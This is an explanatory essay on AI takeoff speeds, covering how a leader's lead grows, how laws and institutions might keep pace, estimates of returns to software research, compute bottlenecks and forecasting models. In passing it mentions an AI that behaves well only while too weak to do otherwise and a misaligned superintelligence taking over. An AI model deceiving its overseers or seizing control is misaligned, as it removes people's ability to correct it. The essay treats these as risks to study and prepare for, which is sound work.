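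A reader commenting on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay asked whether the argument depends on the chance of success in each kind of takeoff. If a fast takeoff is almost hopeless, a little more research may not change the outcome, while the same effort might decide the outcome in a slow one. Someone replied that this matters but that the adjustment should be modest, because nobody has robust evidence about how hard the problem is. In the example above, the slow takeoff becomes the better target if an extra project in the fast one is less than a twenty-fifth as useful as the calculation assumes.

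### How far ahead the leader is

A faster takeoff gives AI progress less time to spread around the world. Davidson therefore expects fewer important competitors and a higher chance that one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage. In a slow takeoff, Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect developers to license their systems to many customers and rivals to have time to catch up. They were unsure whether many competitors would be good overall. Having many would probably preserve something closer to the existing balance of power for a while, and the world would depend less on any single system, including one that behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise.

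Suppose a company reaches every level of capability four months before its closest rival. If both companies then start to progress ten times as fast and the rival stays four months behind, the leader's best system will be ahead by as much progress as used to take forty months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that the effective compute used to train leading models was growing more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold a year, effective compute roughly doubles in four months and grows more than 2,000-fold in forty. Forty months is most of the time between the releases of GPT-2, which wrote grammatical but essentially meaningless text, and GPT-4, which could answer sophisticated questions about science and law.

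The arithmetic assumes that the rival speeds up just as much, four months later. If the rival steals the leader's model, the lead could vanish immediately. If the rival lacks the computing power to speed up, the lead grows in calendar time as well. Turning a technical lead into money, weapons or political influence also takes time, and the leader has only four months before its rival reaches the same capability.

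A lead also gives a company time to test its systems for safety. At either pace, a company with a four-month lead can pause for four months before its rival catches up, but if progress is ten times as fast, the rival makes forty months of ordinary progress during that pause. A company that might want to pause should decide when to do so before the takeoff begins.

Competition may prevent one company or country from gaining too much power in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one, checks on power need to be in place before it begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

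They also argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China might each value a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence more than a 20% chance of having everything. Both could then gain by promising in advance to share, but a country that has already won no longer has that reason to do so. In a fast takeoff, governments may have very little time between starting to take superintelligence seriously and finding out who controls it.

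### A world that has already changed

Christiano thinks the disagreement over takeoff is mostly about what happens before AGI. In *Takeoff speeds*, he expected AI that could produce, say, 50% annual economic growth to arrive before AI that could produce 100%, with a gap of probably years rather than months or decades. AGI would then arrive in a world already in upheaval, with most people alarmed. He thought people who expected a fast takeoff imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

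These futures call for different preparations. In Christiano's scenario, AI may already have changed relations between countries or given cyber attackers an edge over defenders, to use Davidson's examples. KR adds that mass unemployment might have caused unrest, and that an organisation set up to influence AI policy might no longer exist in a useful form. Davidson suggests that a slow takeoff may favour building general influence over making specific plans. KR similarly expects foundational research and the knowledge of people who have thought about the problems in advance to hold up better.

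Specific plans are more useful in a world like that of 2018, because planners already know which ministries, companies and laws will matter. A detailed emergency plan may therefore be most useful in a fast takeoff, even though people have the least time to carry it out.

By the economic measures, the world at the end of 2026 looks much more like the world before a fast takeoff than the world before a slow one. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a year or two should plan to face it with roughly today's officials, laws and agencies.

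Christiano did not think the upheaval of a slow takeoff would be enough to keep people safe. Policymakers would have time to understand AI, and researchers could try different approaches to safety, but he expected all of this to happen within a few years, in a rapidly changing world. He warned that people could easily fail if they did not prepare.

### Laws and institutions

Governments may struggle to keep up because AI speeds up technology much more than it speeds up people. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 taking place within a single decade. In that decade, scientists discover nuclear fission and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that the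 administration would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

If technology advances ten times faster but people don't think or act any faster, they would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each development, as if they were living through a century of ordinary progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Some delays come from rules, which governments can change in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this rule may help explain why the agency took almost a month after the trial results to hold a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The time a minister needs to understand an unfamiliar subject is much harder to shorten.

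Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to pass a law on superintelligence and bring it into force. The table shows when the law takes effect if the gap between a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and superintelligence is six months or three years.

| Work on the law begins | Six-month gap | Three-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| A year before the SAR | Just as superintelligence arrives | 2½ years before superintelligence |
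| When the SAR arrives | 1 year after superintelligence | 1½ years before superintelligence |
| Six months after the SAR, because the company kept it secret | 1½ years after superintelligence | 1 year before superintelligence |

With a three-year gap, the legislature can wait until the SAR exists to start work on a law, and still have time to amend the law if it works badly. With a six-month gap, it has to start at least a year before the SAR exists, when it is harder to persuade people that they need the law.

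*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this kind of mismatch as τ_AI < τ_response, where τ_AI is the typical time between important new capabilities coming into use and τ_response is the time people need to assess them and put adequate safeguards in place. If one comes into use every three months and a response takes 18 months, five more will be in use before the response to the first is ready.

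People may be safe even when the inequality holds, because existing rules may already cover the new behaviour or a company may delay a release until the safeguards are ready. Safeguards also may not be falling further behind, since one good response might make up for several small advances. The gap widens only if AI capability grows faster than people's ability to control it, which assumes that both can be measured on the same scale.

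A slow legislature can therefore do better with broad laws than with narrow ones. A rule that companies must test every more capable system before releasing it could still be useful after five new systems have been released, while a rule about one training method might be obsolete after the first.

Governments can also wait for different evidence in different areas. Sarma and colleagues think security policy should respond to what AI demonstrably can do, even before companies release it, and should assume the earlier of the plausible arrival dates. Labour policy can wait for signs such as job losses and falling wages, but only if the means to respond already exist. Retraining programmes and benefits that workers can keep between jobs take years to legislate and set up. If AI suddenly automated a wide range of office work, retraining might not be enough, because there might be no comparable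 jobs to retrain for.

### Problems that can wait for better AI

If time is short, people might work only on alignment and leave everything else to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a sceptic who argues for this on the grounds that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so the other problems won't matter, while an aligned one can solve them.

They accept this reasoning for some problems but not for others:

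| Task | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Often | If AI soon speeds up drug discovery, it will dwarf the early effort |
| Preparing for nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late, though a few experts would be useful now |
| Preventing someone from using AI to seize power | No | Weaker AI may be enough, and the winner would then control the stronger AI |
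| Agreeing rules for the use of outer space | No | Countries may soon make agreements that last for decades |
| Organising AI researchers to refuse work that crosses agreed red lines | No | They lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs |
| Choosing responsible leaders | No | Politicians and company heads usually hold their positions for years |

The table also shows why the sceptic's choice between aligned and misaligned superintelligence is incomplete. An AI that faithfully follows its owner's instructions could help that owner seize power. A later, wiser AI might know how to restore the balance of power, but whoever had seized it would decide whether anyone could ask that AI for help.

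A fast takeoff makes waiting more attractive because better AI arrives soon after the problem does, but it also leaves people less time to start using that AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that British and American civil servants who do sensitive work cannot easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Officials may also distrust AI advice, or follow it only when they already agree with it. Governments could change their purchasing rules and train staff now, since getting good AI advice even a few months earlier could make an enormous difference during a very rapid takeoff.

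The value of many of these preparations depends on an uncertain forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion this century is more likely than not and could well start within ten years, but they accept that AI progress could slow down and that it might matter only as much as the internet. In that case, training civil servants to use AI would still be worthwhile, but rules for settling other star systems could probably have waited.

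### Is a slower takeoff safer?

A slow takeoff gives people more time to cause harm as well as to prevent it. If more companies and countries can build powerful AI, one of them is more likely to make a disastrous mistake. Ten projects that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe are together about as dangerous as one project with a 10% chance. If a slow takeoff has ten times as many projects, each has to be about ten times safer to keep the total risk the same.

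An aligned AI might not solve this problem. KR points out that an AI could respect human independence and scientific curiosity without stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival. It might also have to compete with misaligned systems that are already in use, and its safety precautions might put it at a disadvantage. People might damage a safe system by tinkering with its goals.

Competition could also lower safety standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if cutting corners speeds up growth, reckless companies and countries will pull ahead and careful ones will relax their rules to keep up. People who want to misuse AI would also have more time to do so, for instance by threatening others with engineered bioweapons. A society that has come to depend on AI may be unwilling to stop using it, even given good evidence of danger.

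A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, includes a less convincing argument for preferring a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff would give AI companies less time to sell products that are almost AGI, so they might be smaller at the crucial moment and more willing to give up profits for safety. A participant tried to set out the steps of this argument, but it was unclear why smaller companies would be more willing to give up profits. A small company with little money might be even more reluctant to delay a product.

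Most of the stronger objections are about the number of competitors, which governments may be able to limit without shortening the takeoff. For example, they could allow only a few projects to build the most powerful systems. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that merging projects to reduce racing could concentrate power in too few hands, so governments would have to trade one risk against the other.

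After considering many of these dangers, KR still concluded that a slow takeoff was probably safer overall, partly because the technical problem would be easier. But KR thought that humanity had a mixed record of cooperating to control dangerous technologies, and that people would need competent institutions or luck to benefit fully from the extra time. KR therefore disagreed with the advice to focus mostly on fast takeoffs.

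### What is worth doing at any speed

Some measures make sense whether a takeoff lasts six months or thirty years. The Asterisk article is evidence for this because its authors disagree strongly about the future. Three of them, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, helped write *AI 2027* and expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change, as with electricity or the internet.

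They nevertheless agreed that AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. They wanted governments to employ more technical experts, and they opposed letting current AI control critical systems on its own. They all thought governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubted one would happen.

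All of that article's authors also thought AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and colleagues thought AI might well match top experts before 2028. This considerable change in their forecasts did not weaken the case for audits and whistleblower protection.

Alignment research is also useful at any speed. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion considered it a top priority both in a fast takeoff with one leader and in a slow one with many competitors. Shlegeris argued that takeoff speed affects which alignment projects are most useful. It has less effect on whether to do alignment research at all.

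MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts, but preparation still has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues caution that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any expense if the possible disaster is bad enough. Badly designed rules could favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open-source development and prevent useful research. They could also prevent inventions, and nobody can count how many.

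How long a measure takes to put in place also matters. A new agency that needs five years to hire and train its staff could help a lot in a slow takeoff but would come too late for a fast one. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting immediately and prioritizing measures that can be carried out quickly. An AI company could give outside auditors access to its systems within weeks, while a government builds the agency that might eventually take over the auditors' work.

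## What would make a takeoff fast or slow?

The time between milestones depends largely on what happens when AI does AI research. Each improvement gives a company a better or larger AI workforce to look for the next one. But researchers usually find the easiest ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the work each improvement takes, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

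The mathematician I. J. Good had only the first effect in mind in 1965, when he wrote that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even if AI can do all the research, progress can fizzle out because ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

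### When progress speeds itself up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the two effects with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of chips runs one AI, which writes one research paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

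But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the next doubling takes less than five weeks, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. Eth and Davidson use the term *software intelligence explosion* for this kind of acceleration, in which AI drives progress by improving its own software, with no growth in computing hardware.

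Outside the toy model, the balance depends on the *returns to software research*, or *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient.

A short calculation shows why 1 is the dividing line:

- To double efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
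- If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, who do any given amount of research in half the time.
- The ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is therefore b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is above 1, b is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Assuming the first doubling takes six months, the table shows five doublings, which together make software 32 times as efficient.

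| Doubling | b = 0.7 (r ≈ 2.1) | b = 1 (r = 1) | b = 1.2 (r ≈ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Third | 2.9 | 6 | 8.6 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6 | 10.4 |
| Fifth | 1.4 | 6 | 12.4 |
| Total | about 17 months | 30 months | about 45 months |

The totals differ by more than two years, but after two doublings the fastest and slowest cases are only three months apart. Someone inside the company might not be able to tell which case they were in until much of the available time had passed.

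The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers produce twice as much research. In practice they may duplicate each other's work, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the "stepping on toes" effect. For a given r, duplication moves b closer to 1, so progress accelerates or slows down more gradually, but r = 1 still separates acceleration from slowdown.

### The starting speed matters too

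Full automation could cause a large jump in the pace of progress before any further acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run AI agents equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate divides OpenAI's capacity of about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI agents used in runs of up to eight hours on one research benchmark.

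This assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than current systems. Forethought's report points out that the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though running costs would fall as software improved.

Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is only 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the first five take only about ten months. That is faster than the accelerating case in the table, where the first doubling takes six months. So a takeoff can be fast even if r is below 1, as long as the initial jump is large and the important milestones are only a few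 doublings away.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Most of the estimates Eth and Davidson use come from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
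| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition estimate is the most relevant to advanced AI. Training efficiency in that field doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and Epoch used the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort. The 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate doesn't settle whether r is above 1. The estimate for algorithms in general is much cruder, since it divides a typical improvement of 28% a year by roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

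These figures mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training, so Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate of r to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly and might have been smaller on fixed hardware. Both adjustments rest on judgement, and either could move r across the dividing line.

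Chan and colleagues cite newer Epoch estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though two of the three 90% ranges include values below 1. Using the averages, they calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, at which point a year of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

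But those averages imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, whereas most economists expect it to less than double output because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubles output and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The same data measure how efficiently companies train AI, but the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently they run it. Nobody knows how similar the returns to research are in the two cases.

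### Experiments need computing power

AI systems that do research need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If a company's AI workforce grew a thousandfold while its hardware stayed fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

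In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for the feedback loop to continue, and the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. A software-driven explosion would then be possible only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that a fixed team of humans could have caused an explosion on its own. Evidence from other industries strongly suggests that new discoveries get harder instead.

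The available estimates of σ are inconclusive because they depend on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that if experiments do have to grow, the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion isn't possible.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a system as large as GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run far more tests with the chips they already had. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also design better experiments, catch bugs before a run starts, and stop a run as soon as they have their answer.

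This reply works only if small experiments remain informative. If a company makes training ten times as efficient and uses the gain to build a model with ten times the effective compute, an experiment at a tenth of the new model's scale uses as much physical compute as a tenth-scale experiment did before.

Some algorithms also help only at large scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that depended on scale. On fixed hardware, gains of that kind might soon run out. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to larger scales because they expected more computing power. With fixed hardware, they might have looked for different ones.

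A shortage of computing power is probably the most serious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion, because it could stop the feedback loop even if AI were excellent at every part of research. A company could learn a lot about this by giving some teams more researchers and others more chips and comparing their progress, but such experiments would be expensive.

### New models take time to train

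A better training method doesn't improve the AI workforce until the company has trained a model with it. The largest training runs can take three months or more, but by the fifth doubling in the accelerating case above, software efficiency doubles in six weeks. To keep up that pace, the company would have to make training runs much shorter or include several doublings in each new model.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the *generation time*. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, AI can go round the loop only a finite number of times by any given date. If each trip also brings a finite improvement, capability can't become infinite by that date, however large the improvements are. The toy model therefore reaches infinite efficiency because it treats progress as continuous.

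A minimum generation time still allows very fast progress. If a company trains a new generation every three months and each one doubles software efficiency, efficiency rises 16-fold in a year. If each generation multiplies efficiency by ten, the yearly rise is 10,000-fold. Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, for example if capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after.

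Companies could also shorten training runs. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, software improvements make training 30 times as efficient. The company uses part of the gain to cut a two-month run to about three weeks, and the rest to train a system with ten times the effective compute. Fast progress gives companies a strong reason to shorten runs, because a model that takes months to train may be obsolete by the time it is finished. Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools or a short round of extra training, don't need a long training run.

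Ord expects these quick methods to reach a limit if the underlying model stays the same. An AI might redesign the software around it in seconds, over and over, but that software provides only a small part of its capability. Ord thinks progress might accelerate as AI shortens the loop, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. On this view, retraining limits how far progress can accelerate, but the steady rate could still be far above today's.

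### Some research tasks resist automation

If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would still take a tenth as long as before. To speed up research further, AI would have to take over some of the remaining tasks, because making it faster at the tasks it already does would not help.

The formula for b avoids this problem by assuming that AI already does all the research, so it is most relevant after a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has been developed. Tadepalli models the period before that and objects to treating AI labour as a single quantity, as the standard model does, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

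Tadepalli separates *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do, from *efficiency*, the research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough:

- **Efficiency returns above 1.** Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the AI labour that the fixed chips supply. Otherwise, automating more tasks just spreads the same chips more thinly.
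- **Capability returns above 1.** Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the amount of research possible with unlimited AI labour. Otherwise, the tasks that only people can do hold everything back.

Rapid progress on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52), because efficiency has been growing only slightly faster than the staff of leading AI companies.

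Tadepalli's central estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. It uses data from the AI evaluator METR on the length of the longest tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

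Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the simulations reflect only the spread of the published evidence. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, which is a clearer result. The cost of running AI may therefore limit the feedback loop more than the range of tasks AI can do.

The capability estimate deserves particular caution because it assumes that the lengths of 96 test tasks reflect how work is distributed in real AI research, and that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. The second assumption may be wrong, since a researcher's hardest decision may take only five minutes. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and gives no special role to AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make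 an explosion more likely.

Cunningham and colleagues used different data to examine whether the loop could already sustain itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculated that a self-sustaining loop would require each extra point to raise research productivity by 15%. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9%, even though they used a probably exaggerated report from Anthropic's engineers that AI made them four times as productive. They also think the gain per point is rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining as AI improves.

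### Software may run out of room

There must be some limit to what software can achieve on a fixed set of chips, however good the researchers are. As AI approaches that limit, r falls towards zero and progress slows.

The limit might be far away. Eth and Davidson argue that people are probably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent that could exist. They also expect the first AI that can do all AI research to need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

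But progress could stall well before any ultimate limit. Low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such ceilings could produce a "growth spurt". If two processes each use half the computing power and AI reduces one's share to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other process.

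A lack of suitable data could also stop AI from improving in some areas while it improves quickly in others. AI can practise programming and mathematics on problems whose answers a computer can check, but biology often requires slow and expensive experiments. AI might therefore become far better at improving its own software without becoming much better at medicine or management. The gap from Automated Coder to SAR could then be short and the gap from SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI long.

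These limits affect how much progress a software intelligence explosion could bring. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that it had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the contribution of more computing power.

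### Slower loops through hardware and industry

AI can also help design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r for hardware of about 7 historically, and about 5 for the graphics processors widely used in AI, though they think these may be somewhat too high. Hardware research may therefore have higher returns than software research, but the loop is slower because new designs must be manufactured, and a chip factory takes years to build. Ord says that replacing the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, for example, could take decades.

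In another loop, better AI earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens at individual companies, and cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Politics can slow this loop. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

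The effects of these loops add up. A software loop slightly too weak to sustain itself could still accelerate if growing revenue kept supplying more chips for experiments. Calculations that hold hardware fixed therefore tend to understate how far AI progress could accelerate over several years, though they are more reasonable for a takeoff lasting a few months.

AI could eventually speed up the rest of technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. In its conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Laboratories, mines and factories might not keep up, and much of that effort could then go to waste unless AI and robots also learned to build and run them.

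A takeoff could therefore come in bursts. Software might improve very quickly for six months, then slow down as the easiest gains ran out or experiments needed more chips than were available. Progress could speed up again two years later, when new factories and data centres opened. Someone who treated the first slowdown as the end of the takeoff would be badly prepared for the second burst.

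## How do forecasting models estimate the gaps between milestones?

A forecasting model turns these feedback loops and bottlenecks into a number of months or years. It needs a measure of the distance between two milestones and an estimate of how quickly AI companies will cover it. Some modellers measure the distance in effective compute, others in years of human research. Some of the models' inputs come from data, and the rest are guesses.

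### The Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model, described in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), forecasts the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, which is Davidson's main measure of takeoff speed. The model measures the distance between these milestones in effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that training AI able to do every task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible.

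The evidence for that figure was weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies a factor of about 90,000. Comparisons between brains of different sizes suggested a factor of only about 100, but they treat intelligence as a single scale. AI may be far better at some tasks than others, so it could automate the first 20% of tasks long before the rest. In a post about the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson pointed out that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, using methods that are nowhere near automating all of them.

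To find out how quickly AI companies would cross the gap, the model repeats four steps:

1. Multiply the efficiency of AI software, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. This gives the run's effective compute.
2. Convert the effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do.
3. Add AI's work to people's work in software research, hardware research and the wider economy.
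4. Use the new totals to update software, hardware and spending, and start again.

Davidson also assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run would then triple each year until it reached a limit, and research spending would grow faster.

In this model, AI speeds up research well before it can do every research task. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output as long as AI keeps pace. If AI does its tasks in huge quantities, output rises further, but the tasks left to people limit the gain. Davidson's best guess was a total gain of between 2 and 8 times. With three-quarters of tasks automated, the gain would be between 4 and about 60 times.

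The estimate of takeoff length changed a lot as Davidson added these effects:

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation with human investment only | 8 |
| Full model with human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with AI doing part of the work | 5 |
| Many simulations with uncertain inputs | 4 |
| The same, allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

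The rough calculation divides the gap, four factors of ten, by an average speed of half a factor of ten a year. The full model includes delays that the rough calculation ignores, so its initial estimate is longer. Including AI's own contribution then cuts the time by a factor of about 2.5. The simulations shorten it further because they exclude impossible combinations, such as a huge gap between 20% and 100% when AI that can do everything is fairly easy to train.

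The simulations had a median of three years, but a tenth took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. Davidson's own median was also three years. The model barely covers what happens after AI can do everything, though Davidson guessed that superintelligence would follow within a year. It also leaves out shortages of training data and delays in putting AI to work.

Some of the inputs to Davidson's model now look badly out of date. He assumed that software efficiency doubled every two and a half years, but by 2025 he and Eth estimated that it doubled about every six months. According to the AI Futures Project, the model originally predicted that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040, but updating it with newer data on computing power and algorithms moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Later modellers still kept the model's approach of simulating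 AI's growing contribution to its own development.

### Human research time, divided by AI's speed-up

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the gaps in the *AI 2027* scenario more directly. For each gap, it estimates how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or additional chips, then divides that time by an estimate of how much AI would speed up software progress. If people alone would need four years and AI makes progress eight times as fast on average, the gap lasts six months.

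The forecast starts from a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder (AC). To reach it, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its best human coder. The forecast assumes this happens in March 2027, as in *AI 2027*. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in this forecast must also be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the people it replaces.

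| Gap | Human-only time (median) | AI's speed-up, from start to end of the gap | Forecast length (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| SAR to Superintelligent AI Researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher to superintelligence (ASI) | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

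The speed-up rises exponentially during each gap, so the early part of the work takes most of the calendar time. With the speed-up rising this way, the four years of human work in the first gap take just under five months. The median estimate is a little lower because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

The medians for the three gaps add up to about nine months, but the median for all three together is about a year because the slow outcomes are very slow. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

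#### Where the human-only times come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the four-year median for the first gap by combining several possibilities. The missing research skills might need only new training exercises, which people could design in about two years. They might instead need much more computing power or a scientific discovery, either of which could take around five years.

The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns, in which each equal step in ability requires total research to grow by the same proportion. Suppose people would take 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and another 5 to match its best. Total research has then grown by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so total research has to grow by half two more times, to about 34 years, which is 19 more than the first 15.

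The result depends heavily on the starting guess. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, total research would have doubled, from 10 years to 20. That total would then have to double twice more, to 80 years, so the next gap would take 60 years of human work.

#### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the 25-fold speed-up partly by imagining that everyone at the company worked 30 times as fast but had the same number of chips. Each person would have much less computing power per hour of thought, so they guessed that progress would be only about seven times as fast. They multiplied this by 3 for having far more workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. They then roughly halved the result, to 26, because copies of the same AI would share the same blind spots.

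The forecasters also tried multiplying together estimates for each way AI could save time, such as catching bugs early and running smaller experiments. This gave a 417-fold speed-up, which they thought was too high. They had used the same method to get the fivefold speed-up for the superhuman coder. They acknowledged that this figure could be too high for the same reason, but kept it because they thought other omissions biased it downward.

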